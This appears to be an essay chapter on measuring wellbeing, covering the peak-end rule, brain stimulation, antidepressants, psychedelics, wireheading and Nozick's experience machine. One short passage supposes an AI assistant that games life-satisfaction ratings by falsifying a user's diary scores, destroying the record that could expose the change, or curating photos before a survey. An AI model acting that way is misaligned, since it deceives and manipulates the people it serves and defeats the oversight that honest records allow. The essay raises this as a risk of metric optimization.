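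Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) asked patients to rate their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. The procedures lasted between 4 and 69 minutes. Patients' later judgments of the total pain closely followed how much it had hurt at the worst moment and in the last three minutes. The length of the procedure made no significant difference, even when patients judged the pain a month afterwards. The doctors and nurses showed the same pattern when they judged how much each patient had suffered.

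Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, then randomly assigned 682 patients to a standard procedure or to one with a different ending, in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Doctors learned each patient's assignment from a sealed envelope opened only at the final stage, so they couldn't treat the two groups differently before then.

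| | Standard procedure | Extended procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Worst pain (0–10) | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Pain in the last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average pain (0–10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Length in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Remembered discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

Patients given the gentler ending rated the procedure half a point better from memory. The effect on whether they came back is less certain, because the 5 percentage point difference in return rates could easily be chance. It became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for medical history, the reason for the procedure and what the doctor found. After that adjustment, the odds of returning were 41 per cent higher, with a confidence interval of 2 to 96 per cent.

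The trial is good evidence that a gentler ending makes patients remember a procedure as less painful. People often cite it as proof that patients remember more pain as less, but total pain was about the same in both groups. The extended procedure was less than a minute longer on average, and multiplying average pain by length gives about 97 for the extended group and 99 for the standard group. The cold-water experiment is better evidence that people will accept extra pain for a gentler ending.

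### Would a simple average do as well?

In the colonoscopy trial, patients' average pain correlated more strongly with the discomfort they remembered than did either the worst moment or the last three minutes alone. The correlations were 0.56 for average pain, 0.44 for the worst moment, 0.33 for the last three minutes and 0.10 for the procedure's length.

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, pooled 174 results from many kinds of experience. The peak-end measure correlated with people's later ratings at 0.58, a large effect, but the average across the whole experience predicted those ratings about equally well. The experience's length had essentially no effect on them. The evidence is therefore stronger for duration neglect than for the idea that people give special weight to peaks and ends.

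The peak-end rule and the average are hard to separate because they usually rank experiences in the same order. Cojuharenco and Ryvkin, in *Peak-End rule versus average utility*, identify two reasons. People perceive the same thing differently, so a patient who is very sensitive to pain will tend to have a higher peak, end and average. Impressions also persist from one moment to the next, so the final minute resembles the minutes before it.

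When an experience has many different parts, its overall rating seems to follow the average of those parts more closely than the peak and the end. Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019), in *From Experience to Memory*, showed 40 students a virtual-reality film of about 14 minutes. The viewer is an android brought to life by two delighted scientists, one of whom later kills the other and deletes the android's mind. The students rated how pleasant and how exciting they found each episode, and the averages of these ratings predicted their overall ratings better than the peaks and ends did. However, they rated the episodes after the film, so those ratings also relied on memory.

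*End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* describes a similar pattern for whole days, from a study in which people in three countries reconstructed the previous day episode by episode. Their average feeling, weighted by how long each episode lasted, best predicted their rating of the day, and they largely ignored how the day ended. This doesn't contradict duration neglect, because every day is the same length. People may notice that they spent most of Tuesday bored and still pay little attention to whether a bad spell lasted three weeks or six.

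The influence of peaks and ends may also fade. In a study of holidays that Strijbosch and colleagues cite, peaks and ends predicted travellers' ratings one day and three weeks after the trip, but not seven weeks after.

### From an hour to a life

In *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001) asked people to judge whole lives. People rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly as better than the same life with extra years that were only mildly pleasant. The researchers called this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died at 24. People also rated a terrible life as more desirable if it had extra years that were bad but not terrible. They named this effect after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, the Russian writer who survived the Soviet labour camps. Both effects were weaker when the extra years came in the middle of the life.

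Bad memory can't explain these answers, since the people judging the lives had not lived them. In an earlier study by Varey and Kahneman, people saw another person's discomfort ratings as a row of numbers and judged 2-5-8-4 much less unpleasant than 2-5-8. The problem seems to come partly from how people combine moments into an overall judgment, so an accurate record might not solve it.

A life-satisfaction question differs from all of these tasks. The ONS asks people how satisfied they are "nowadays", and because their lives are still going on, they can consider the most recent stretch but not an ending. Any special influence that stretch has is hard to distinguish from mood at the time of the survey, which has only a small effect on life satisfaction. People also consider things that aren't episodes, such as their health or whether they have someone to count on.

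The closest evidence comes from *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 1,889 people in Germany and Poland reported four or five times a day for four weeks how happy they felt, and then gave an overall judgment. The table shows how much of the variation in those judgments the momentary reports explained.

| Final question | Average of all reports | Average, plus best and last reports |
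|---|---|---|
| "In general, I feel happy" | 45.7% | 48.1% |
| "Over the past 4 weeks, I felt happy" | 34.2% | 34.9% |
| What was your average response over the four weeks? | 54.9% | 55.1% |

Only the improvement in the top row was statistically significant. The best and last moments added little to the average. They mattered most for the vaguest question, which is also the most like a life-satisfaction question. That question still asks about feelings, though, so these moments could have a larger or smaller effect on someone's judgment of their life.

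Participants also remembered the four weeks as both happier and more anxious than they had reported at the time. Researchers have usually attributed such gaps to memory, but *The "Memory-Experience Gap" for Affect Does Not Reflect a General Memory Bias* (Anvari, Moeck and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to doubt this. Its 399 participants rated both pleasant and unpleasant feelings as more intense for the whole week than the average of their daily ratings. But when they rated each day again from memory at the end of the week, their ratings were lower than the original ones. The gap may come from how people summarise a long period. If so, a survey office could change the score by asking about the past week instead of yesterday.

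### Saving the best week for last

An employer who wants a good staff survey could move the pleasant work to the week before it. Scharbert and colleagues also ran their analysis with people's best and last weeks in place of single moments. Converted into points on the scales they used, their results imply roughly

change in general happiness = 0.48 × change in average feeling + 0.20 × change in best week + 0.12 × change in last week

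Feelings are rated from 1 to 6, and general happiness from 1 to 5. Suppose staff would normally have four weeks at 4, but after the rearrangement they have three weeks at 3.5 and a final week at 5. Their average feeling falls from 4 to 3.875, but the ratings for their best week and their last week both rise by a point, so the formula predicts a rise of 0.26 points in general happiness.

The employer might not get that much. The weights come from comparing different people, and they may not predict the effect of rearranging one person's month. Average, best and last weeks are also so closely correlated that the separate weights are uncertain. But the rearrangement would cost almost nothing, and a survey that asked only for an overall judgment would not reveal that the month had got worse. Asking people how they feel at random moments throughout the month would reveal the decline.

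Providers can arrange a good ending more easily when a service ends on a definite date. A hospital could send its questionnaire on the day of discharge, after a good meal and a kind word from the consultant. A language school could hand out its forms at a party on the last evening. The holiday study suggests that some of this advantage would disappear if somebody else sent the questionnaire two months later.

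Because of duration neglect, a powerful optimizer maximising how highly people rated whole lives would gain nothing by adding five mildly pleasant years to the end of a wonderful life, and might prevent them. The WELLBY avoids this mistake because it adds up the scores for every year, so five more years at 6 count as 30 WELLBYs. But a single answer may stand for a whole year, so a long bad spell can go almost uncounted if it is over well before the survey.

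An optimizer could also change what people recall. *Misremembering pain* (2019) notes that people often fail to notice false information about their own decisions and preferences, and applies the same approach to memories of pain. An AI assistant that kept someone's diary could tell them that they had rated March a 7 when they had rated it a 4. It might also raise their rating without lying, by showing them genuine photographs of their best week just before the survey. Altering the diary would do more lasting damage, because it would also destroy the record that could expose the change.

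### When should memory count?

Doctors face a version of this problem even when they have no wish to deceive. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, asks whether doctors should prolong a patient's pain with a milder ending if doing so will make the patient judge the whole episode less bad. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, argues that the experiments pose no serious ethical dilemma.

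Memories matter partly because they affect later experience. People enjoy remembering a good holiday and dread a procedure that they remember as awful. Kahneman's sum can include these effects. In the earlier example, the extra minutes, rated 5 and 2, add 7 to the patient's total pain. If the better memory spares her ten minutes of dread rated 1 before her next appointment, her total is 3 lower overall. The benefit could be far larger if the better memory persuades her to have a test that finds a cancer early. In the 2003 trial, 64 per cent of patients who ranked the colonoscopy as the mildest of eight unpleasant experiences came back for another, compared with 45 per cent of those who ranked it as the worst.

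This argument supports a gentler ending only when the later benefits outweigh the extra pain. A hospital that wanted better ratings would have reason to extend the procedure even for a patient who would never need another one.

People may also value an experience for reasons that a sum of feelings leaves out. A mountaineer might spend most of a climb cold and frightened and still be right to value it, because reaching the summit mattered more to her than comfort. Her memory then includes a judgment of the climb's worth, so it would be a mistake to correct it with minute-by-minute ratings. The cold water had no comparable value, and Kahneman and colleagues found no sign in the students' comments that they saw any advantage in the extra 30 seconds.

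A doctor can find out which kind of case it is by asking the patient beforehand. Some patients would accept two more minutes of milder pain for a better memory of the experience, and others would want the doctor to stop at once. An optimizer scored only on what patients say afterwards has no reason to ask.

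## Can drugs or brain stimulation raise reported satisfaction?

Experiments that put people in a good mood for a few minutes had little effect on their life satisfaction. Drugs and electrodes can change mood more strongly and for much longer, so they might affect life satisfaction more. Researchers have known since the 1950s that stimulating parts of the brain can take over an animal's behaviour. They know much less about whether it makes people happier, and they have rarely asked the people they stimulate to rate their lives as a whole.

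### Electrodes in rats and people

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner of McGill University reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever to receive electrical stimulation of certain parts of the brain, which became known as pleasure centres. According to *On 'modified human agents'*, a history of American neuroscience, a rat would also return to the spot where it had received the stimulation, as if looking for more.

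Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, began implanting electrodes in people in the same decade. His patients lived in institutions and had epilepsy, schizophrenia, depression or other severe conditions. He hoped to find the source of their illnesses and perhaps cure them, according to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*. Some patients felt pleasure, but the treatment did little for their schizophrenia, and infections and seizures were common at first, according to *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders*.

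In an experiment Heath's group published in 1963, a 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight parts of his brain could stimulate himself with a lever and a button, while the researchers kept changing which electrode each controlled. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* uses this as a clear example of mind control. Heath also tried to "eliminate" homosexuality by stimulating the brain's reward system during heterosexual sex, which *Your Thoughts are (were) Free!* describes as forced. Patients in an institution could not easily refuse these experiments, and they bore the risks of surgery for research that had little to do with their own health.

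### Wanting without liking

Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, argues that a rat may press a lever thousands of times without enjoying the result. He separates "liking", the pleasure a reward gives, from "wanting", the urge to get it. The two usually occur together, but they depend on different brain systems. Wanting relies on a large network that uses the chemical dopamine, while liking relies on a few small areas that respond to other chemicals, including the brain's own opioids.

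Researchers can measure how much a rat likes a taste by watching its face, because rats gape and shake their heads at bitter tastes but not at sweet ones. Berridge and Robinson destroyed almost all of the dopamine neurons in some rats' reward systems, and the rats lost motivation but reacted to sweetness as positively as before. Rats with extra dopamine work harder for sugar but don't appear to enjoy it more. Some people who take high doses of dopamine-like drugs for Parkinson's disease start to gamble or shop compulsively, typically without reporting intense pleasure.

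Wanting doesn't require a conscious feeling. In an experiment Berridge cites, cocaine users worked for infusions of the drug and chose them over salt water even when the dose was too low for them to feel anything.

Electrodes can also produce sudden urges. One woman became extremely talkative when doctors first turned on her electrodes, and with further stimulation she fell in love with two neurologists and tried to kiss people. Another patient, a man in Cologne, said he had never seen the city's cathedral and went the next day.

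Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes an extreme case from 1986, in which doctors gave a middle-aged American woman an electrode and a hand-held control to relieve chronic pain. She found the stimulation erotic and spent whole days using it. Over two years she lost interest in her husband and children, neglected to wash, several times developed an irregular heartbeat, and got an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current.

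The woman said the stimulation was pleasurable, and it may have been. But her compulsion isn't evidence of how pleasurable it was, because she could have wanted the stimulation intensely while getting little or no pleasure from it. Her description may not settle the question either, because intense wanting can make everything seem more attractive, which a person could mistake for pleasure. Someone judging her wellbeing by her choices would have concluded that these were the best two years of her life.

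Raising pleasure itself looks harder. In rats, injecting opioid-like chemicals into the right spot can double or triple the signs of liking. But each spot is only about a cubic millimetre, and several have to be active together. If researchers stimulate one and suppress another, the extra liking disappears, though the extra wanting may remain.

### "A little happier"

In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon implants electrodes in the brain and connects them to a battery under the skin, usually near the collarbone. The procedure is an established treatment for Parkinson's disease, and psychiatrists have tested it for depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder.

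"How Happy Is Too Happy?", a 2012 article by the neurologist Matthis Synofzik and two colleagues, describes a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety, whose brain implant had already helped with his symptoms. After a battery change, Synofzik tried several strengths of stimulation and asked him to rate his wellbeing and anxiety from 1 to 10. At the weakest, his wellbeing was about 2 and his anxiety 8. At a much stronger setting, he smiled broadly, rated his wellbeing 10 and felt no anxiety. He described the next setting up as "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7.

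They settled on a middle setting, at which he felt roughly normal. The next day he asked to be "a little happier" for the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, saying that people need room for their mood to rise and fall with events. Synofzik and his colleagues thought nobody had shown that raising happiness this way would benefit the patient, though they did not consider it necessarily unethical. The man soon stopped coming to his check-ups, so they never learned what happened to him.

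This is among the most direct demonstrations that a doctor can move someone's rating from near the bottom of a scale to the top within one appointment, without changing anything else in their life. However, the man was rating how he felt at that moment, and Synofzik did not ask how satisfied he was with his life. The highest rating also lasted only as long as the test.

Stimulation for depression often has a quieter effect. Helen Mayberg and Andres Lozano's first patient, treated in 2003, described a sudden calm, like noticing the first shoots after a long winter. The calm vanished when they switched off the current. Mayberg told Nautilus that she brings patients "from minus 10 to 0" and that the rest is up to them. One of her patients, who used to have an alcohol problem, went home and waited for the electrodes to make her feel drunk or euphoric, and Mayberg had to explain that they wouldn't.

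### Does stimulation relieve depression?

Early studies, in which everyone knew the current was on, were very encouraging, and some reported that more than 80 per cent of patients responded after six months. Blinded trials have been less encouraging. *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* describes one trial in which 10 of 25 patients improved significantly, and two larger trials that stopped early because interim results showed no significant difference between real and sham stimulation.

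Patients who keep their implants often do better later. Figee, Riva Posse and Mayberg (2025), in *Symptom specific deep brain stimulation for depression*, cite a meta-analysis in which half of 275 patients with severe depression were long-term responders. These patients had been ill for years and other treatments had failed, so it is unlikely that so many improved by chance. But without a comparison group, the effect of the stimulation can't be separated from that of years of close medical attention. As of July 2025, no regulator had approved the treatment for depression, and new trials were under way in the US and Europe.

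The results may be mixed because patients need stimulation in different places or at different times. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* describes the design of a US trial that tests this. Doctors first place temporary electrodes in several parts of the brain and spend days finding out where stimulation helps. They then implant a permanent device that responds to a pattern of brain activity linked to the patient's symptoms. In the last stage, patients receive responsive and fixed-schedule stimulation at different times, without knowing which they are getting.

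In Shanghai, researchers implanted electrodes in 26 people with depression and identified brain signals that predicted who would improve (*Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers*). These signals could help doctors choose patients, but evidence that the stimulation caused the improvement has to come from the blinded part of the trial.

Focused ultrasound needs no surgery. A device outside the head concentrates sound waves on a small part of the brain. Prasad, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Focused ultrasound neuromodulation for psychiatric disorders*, reviewed the trials in psychiatric patients, which were all small. These four show the range of results:

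| Participants | Comparison | Result | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 people with mild to moderate depression | Sham | Slightly less worry, no change in depression | No difference after one month |
| 26 people with major depression | Sham | Just over half of treated patients responded | Still present after two weeks |
| 22 people in a depressive episode | Sham | Less depression after 24 hours among those who followed the protocol | No difference after seven days |
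| 5 people with depression that had resisted treatment | None | Symptoms fell by 61 per cent on average | Mostly faded within five weeks |

In the trial with 22 people, the benefit was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included everyone who had enrolled. The study of five people used an acoustic lens made to fit each patient's skull.

Ultrasound has also improved the mood of healthy volunteers. *Using Low-Intensity Focused Ultrasound to Treat Depression and Anxiety Disorders* describes a 2019 study in which mood was better 20 and 30 minutes after a single session. This short-term improvement does not show a lasting change in how people see their lives.

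### Antidepressants and life satisfaction

Most antidepressant trials use symptom scales, which cover things such as low mood, sleep and guilt. *Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors versus placebo in patients with major depressive disorder*, a review of the most common class of antidepressants, found 70 trials that reported whether patients' symptoms had halved, but only six that measured quality of life.

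The few available results favour the drugs. In one of those six trials, scores on a questionnaire about enjoyment and satisfaction rose by about 11 points with paroxetine and 5 with placebo, a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations. If life satisfaction rose by the same number of standard deviations, it would gain roughly half a point on the scale in the Australian survey, but that is a guess based on a different questionnaire.

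Evidence from outside clinical trials is less favourable. *Antidepressants and health-related quality of life (HRQoL) for patients with depression* found in a national US survey that the mental health scores of people taking antidepressants rose by 1.28 points, compared with 1.13 for people with depression who weren't taking them. This difference could easily be due to chance. People who take antidepressants may also be sicker to begin with, which would hide some of the benefit.

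Meule and Voderholzer studied life satisfaction in 9,649 people with mental disorders. *The Impact of Mood Disorders on Adherence, on Life Satisfaction* reports that it rose during hospital treatment, and that the rise was linked to a fall in depressive symptoms. At discharge, patients were still less satisfied than people without a disorder. This is good evidence that depression and life satisfaction change together, but it can't separate the effects of drugs from those of therapy, rest or time.

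### Psychedelics and the problem of guessing

Psychedelics have produced more striking reports. In a 2016 trial of psilocybin, the active ingredient in magic mushrooms, over 80 per cent of patients with life-threatening cancer said a high dose had increased their wellbeing or life satisfaction at least moderately. The paper on the trial, *Psilocybin produces substantial and sustained decreases in depression and anxiety*, also reports that the benefits lasted six months and that friends, relatives and colleagues noticed changes in the patients' attitudes and behaviour. In another study, *The phenomenology of psilocybin's experience mediates subsequent persistent psychological effects*, 24 of 39 participants reported a moderate or large increase.

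These questions ask people whether the drug changed their lives, instead of asking them to rate their lives before and after. The students who took Ross's useless study skills course also believed they had improved. Reports from friends and colleagues are therefore stronger evidence, although friends may have known about the treatment and expected a change.

A 2021 trial compared psilocybin with the antidepressant escitalopram over six weeks. The two did not differ significantly on the main measure, a questionnaire about symptoms. *Well-being as a primary endpoint in clinical trials* points out that psilocybin did better on scales of wellbeing and of work and social functioning. If those differences are real, a trial that measures only symptoms can miss a benefit. But they were among many secondary results, some of which would probably have looked favourable by chance.

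People can usually tell whether they have taken a psychedelic, and this is the larger difficulty. In an English trial, all 13 participants asked in the psilocybin group guessed correctly, as did 7 of 10 in the placebo group (*Psilocybin-assisted therapy for treatment-resistant major depressive disorder in a public healthcare setting*). *Psilocybin Therapy for Clinicians With Symptoms of Depression From Frontline Care* reports on a trial in which depressed doctors and nurses received either psilocybin or niacin, a vitamin. Two hours later, participants and staff could tell every time which one had been given.

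Someone who knows they got the drug may expect to feel better and say so, while someone who got the vitamin may be disappointed and report feeling worse. Both reactions widen the gap between the groups. One way to allow for this is to compare psychedelic trials with antidepressant trials in which everyone knew what they were taking. *Psychedelic Safety and Clinical Outcomes Across Exposure Patterns* reports that one such analysis found no significant difference in how much depression improved. This suggests that expectation accounts for some of psilocybin's apparent advantage, but it doesn't show that the treatments are equally good, because the trials had different patients and amounts of therapy.

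Patients' guesses about which drug they took are an even bigger problem for life satisfaction than for sleep or absence from work, because the patient's answer is the only measurement. An independent interviewer who doesn't know which drug the patient took still has to rely on that answer.

### Tolerance and withdrawal

Tolerance means that the same dose has less effect after repeated use. Withdrawal is the set of unpleasant effects that can follow when someone stops taking a drug their body has adjusted to. A simple model covers both:

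change in mood = direct effect of the drug − the body's adjustment

Suppose a drug raises someone's mood by 2 points on the first day, but over several weeks an opposing adjustment grows from 0 to 1.5 points, shrinking the benefit to 0.5. If the person then stops taking the drug, its direct effect disappears at once but the adjustment takes time to fade, so their mood falls to 1.5 points below where it started. A survey would record a large gain in the first week of use and a loss in the week after stopping.

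Addiction can be worse than this model implies, because wanting may grow as pleasure fades. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* describes people who want a drug intensely long after it has stopped giving them pleasure, even though they know it harms them.

Tolerance varies a great deal among drugs and implants. Depressed patients with implants don't seem to develop it. If anything, the benefits grow over time, according to Canada's treatment guideline, the *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update*. Mayberg nevertheless expects that people who had their reward system stimulated would "demand more and more current". Thomas Schläpfer, who stimulates part of that system in depressed patients, says he has never seen it make them manic. Mayberg and Schläpfer could both be right if relieving an illness and adding pleasure to an ordinary mood have different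 long-term effects.

### Mood, satisfaction and functioning

A treatment might improve someone's mood, their answer to a life-satisfaction question, or their ability to work, look after themselves and keep up friendships, but it won't necessarily improve all three.

The psychiatrist Damiaan Denys treated a young woman for obsessive-compulsive disorder with brain stimulation. At one setting she suddenly felt very happy, but her compulsions were no better. She asked him to leave the stimulation on, but he switched it off, saying that his job was to relieve her symptoms and not to make her happy. Schermer (2011) concludes in *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement* that feeling good probably hadn't improved her life much, since her compulsions may still have kept her from work and relationships.

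People can also be unhappy after brain stimulation that their doctors consider a success. *Successful DBS* (Strothjohann, Holzinger and colleagues, 2016) describes five such patients with Parkinson's disease. One 65-year-old man could move well but felt as if his medication had worn off. He took extra doses against advice and left rehabilitation dissatisfied and angry.

| Case | Mood or symptoms | Life satisfaction | Functioning |
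|---|---|---|---|
| Synofzik's patient at the stronger setting | Much better | Not asked | Not tested |
| Denys's patient | Much better | Not asked | Compulsions unchanged |
| Five people with Parkinson's disease | Unhappy | Not measured | Doctors judged treatment successful |
| Hospital patients with mental disorders | Better | Higher | Not reported |
| Psilocybin compared with escitalopram | No clear difference on the main scale | Higher on a wellbeing scale | Better |

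The best-supported link is between symptoms and life satisfaction in people being treated for mental illness. There is weaker evidence that wellbeing and functioning improve together after psilocybin. The two cases of sudden happiness provide no evidence about whether life satisfaction rose too. Denys's patient could have felt wonderful and still rated her life a 4, because she knew how much harm her compulsions were doing.

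### When is it treatment?

Wireheading means raising a reward or pleasure signal directly instead of bringing about what the signal is meant to track. An electrode that relieves depression also acts directly on the brain, so we can't tell wireheading from treatment by the method alone.

Even when a person is ill, whether making them happier counts as treatment depends on the definition of health, and Schermer compares several. If health is normal functioning for the species, making Denys's patient happy without relieving her compulsions was not treatment. If health is the ability to achieve one's most important goals, and one of hers was to be happy, it might have been. Under the World Health Organization's definition, which includes complete mental and social wellbeing, almost anything that makes people feel better would qualify.

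A more useful test is whether someone's mood and judgment still respond to their life. A wireheaded person would go on rating their life 9 after losing a friend, their job and their house. Depression can keep a person from enjoying good news and convince them that a decent life is worthless. Successful treatment lets them get out of bed to see a friend, enjoy the visit, and still be upset when the friend moves away. If they now rate their life 7 instead of 3, part of the rise comes from a better life and part from seeing it more accurately.

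This test leaves some hard cases. Schermer accepts that if nothing else could help Denys's patient, and she understood where her happiness came from, she might reasonably prefer that happiness to being both disabled and miserable. The happiness would then be a kind of pain relief, even if the cause remained untreated.

Nobody has shown that wireheading can reliably raise life satisfaction. To show this, researchers would have to keep healthy people's mood well above its usual level for years, without tolerance, mania or compulsive use, and find that their ratings of their lives rose too. *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values* may come closest. In this placebo-controlled study, people reported more appreciation for life and greater self-acceptance 85 days after taking the drug. But 85 days is less than a quarter of the year that a WELLBY covers, and appreciation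 for life is not the same as life satisfaction.

Cost is a smaller obstacle. Nautilus puts the price of deep brain stimulation at $70,000 to $120,000, not including new batteries every three to five years. At the Treasury's 2021 value, a 2-point rise in life satisfaction would be worth £26,000 a year, so the treatment could pay for itself within a few years even if the person's circumstances never improved.

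## Would people choose a life that only feels good?

Brain stimulation can change someone's mood within minutes, but it leaves them with the same job, home and family. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would replace all of these with experiences the person chose. You would float in a tank while scientists stimulated your brain through electrodes, so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend. Once inside, you would believe it was real. Everyone else could plug in too, so nobody would need you to stay outside.

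In the 1974 version of Nozick's experience machine, people come out every two years to choose their next experiences. In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick made the choice permanent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* calls the permanent version a cleaner test, since some people refuse the earlier offer only because coming out every two years sounds depressing.

Nozick expected most people to refuse the machine, for three reasons. People want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, but "someone floating in a tank is an indeterminate blob" (quoted in *Happiness, Psychology, and Degrees of Realism*). And the machine would confine them to a world that other people had made up. Nozick then added a second machine that would give people any character they wanted, and a third that would produce any effect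 they wanted to have on the world. He thought people would still object, because they want to live their lives themselves.

Philosophers have mostly used the machine against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a person's life better or worse for them. The argument runs like this:

1. If hedonism is true, only how a life feels can make it better or worse for the person living it.
2. A life in the machine would feel better than an ordinary life.
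3. So if hedonism is true, most people would be better off in the machine.
4. Most people would nevertheless refuse to plug in, even leaving aside their duties to others.
5. The best explanation is that contact with reality is good for people in itself.
6. So hedonism is probably false.

The same argument applies to any theory on which only states of mind matter, including the view that a life goes well if the person living it is satisfied. The argument isn't conclusive, because most people might value something that isn't good for them, but at least 28 scholars have still treated it as a decisive refutation. Since about 2010, experiments have cast doubt on whether step 5 gives the best explanation.

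### From 10 to 68 per cent

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers gave first-year philosophy and marketing students seven versions of the question, one per student. Weijers later surveyed Americans online and presented the results in the workshop talk *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018). Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared the experience machine with a pill. Rowland, in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017), asked about two equally happy lives. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* report a large 2020 poll of philosophers.

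| What people considered | Survey | Chose the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's 1974 machine | Weijers, 79 students | 16% |
| "Would you enter?", with no details | PhilPapers, 1,642 philosophers | 13% |
| A short description of the machine | Hindriks and Douven | 29% |
| A pill that gives pleasant experiences | Hindriks and Douven | 53% |
| A permanent place in a machine that works perfectly | Weijers, 140 Americans | 42% |
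| The same, when friends and family have all gone into their own machines | Weijers, 101 Americans | 68% |
| Advice to a stranger who has spent half his life in a machine | Weijers, about 80 students | 55% |
| Advice to the same stranger, if he would be equally happy either way | Rowland, 81 people online | 10% |

The question put to philosophers is hard to interpret. Bourget and Chalmers, in *Editors' thoughts*, say that perhaps they should have asked whether it is rational to enter the experience machine, not whether people would. A philosopher who thinks the machine would be good for her might still answer no because she has young children. In the same poll, 13 per cent of those asked about wellbeing accepted or leaned towards hedonism or a similar view, and 53 per cent favoured an objective list, on which some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

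Nozick told readers to ignore their duties and assume that the experience machine works, but many people don't follow these instructions. Of the students who refused the machine in Weijers's survey, 34 per cent gave reasons that contradicted the description, such as a fear that it would break down. Weijers also discounted refusals from people who called the machine scary or unnatural. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reasonably objects to this, since much of Nozick's case against the machine was that it is artificial.

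Guido Löhr tested whether trained philosophers are better at accepting the thought experiment as described. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the others ignored part of the description or read something extra into it. "I cannot ignore my husband and son," one philosopher wrote. The philosophers were also inconsistent across different versions of the machine, though slightly less so than everyone else. Their large majority against entering is therefore not much better evidence than the students'.

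Someone who gives a poor reason on a survey may still have had a better one. Weijers accepts that some people may have decided first and thought of a justification afterwards.

### People who are already inside

If people refuse the machine because they value reality, they should also want to leave it if they learn they are already inside. Adam Kolber suggested this test in 1994, and Felipe De Brigard carried it out in 2010. In De Brigard's story, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man comes to your door and apologises. He explains that your brain has been plugged into a machine by mistake and that your whole life has been a computer program, then asks whether you would like him to unplug you.

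About 24 students answered each version. When students were told that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent preferred to stay in the machine. Half preferred to stay when told they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and 46 per cent when told nothing about their real life. In another version, students were told only that their real life was nothing like the one they knew, and 59 per cent preferred to stay. Basil Smith later put a similar question to a more varied group of people in two countries, and 71 per cent preferred to stay.

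De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) gives everyday examples. Researchers rewarded students at random with a mug or a chocolate bar, and only about 10 per cent took the chance to swap. In a study of electricity customers, one group had a reliable, expensive supply and the other a cheaper, less reliable one. About 60 per cent of each group preferred the service they already had, and 6 per cent preferred the other group's.

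If the same people had answered both Weijers's question about entering an experience machine and De Brigard's about leaving one for an unfamiliar life, and 84 per cent had stayed out and 59 per cent had stayed in, at least 43 per cent (84 + 59 − 100) would have stayed wherever they already were. This is only an illustration, because nobody has asked one group both questions and De Brigard's samples were tiny. But it suggests that a large share of the refusals to enter may have little to do with a preference for reality.

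Staying put can be rational, though, because someone who enters or leaves the machine loses everyone they have ever known. Smith criticised De Brigard's experiments on these grounds, and Weijers's American surveys support the criticism. Willingness to enter rose from 42 to 68 per cent in a scenario where participants' friends and family had already gone into machines and could no longer be reached. Weijers concludes that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable to people. Similarly, the pill may be popular because it changes how people feel without taking them away from anyone. It also raises the separate question of whether it is good to feel delighted when nothing delightful has happened.

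Weijers tried to keep people's attachment to their own lives from influencing their answers by asking about a stranger, Boris. Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine, where he had nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences, and must now choose permanently between the machine and reality. Either way, he will forget the choice and believe that he is in reality. Of about 80 students, about 55 per cent said the machine would be best for him, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Weijers concludes that this version gives no strong evidence for or against theories like hedonism.

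It is unclear how much of the rise from 16 to 55 per cent came from removing status quo bias. In an earlier round in 2011, telling participants that Boris had already spent half his life in a machine raised the share choosing it from 48 to 60 per cent. In the later round, the same detail seems to have made almost no difference. Choosing for a stranger also removes some attachment, but it may make people more cautious about imposing their own values.

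Status quo bias can't explain why some students left. About two-fifths of those whose real life was unfamiliar gave up everything they knew, with no promise of more pleasure. Some may have been curious or have expected something better, but the simplest explanation is that they cared whether their lives were real. The bias also can't explain why so many more people stayed when leaving meant prison than when it meant a life in Monaco, so pleasure evidently matters to them as well.

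### Two lives that feel the same

Someone can care about pleasure and reality at once. A simple way to write this is

value of a life = pleasure + r × contact with reality

where r is how much contact with reality is worth. A hedonist holds that r is exactly zero. Suppose Boris would have 80 units of pleasure in the machine and 40 outside it, and that only the outside life has contact with reality, which we count as 1. Someone who sets r at 30 would still send him back to the machine, by 80 to 70. Rowland argues that many of Weijers's students may have reasoned this way, so their answers don't show that they were hedonists.

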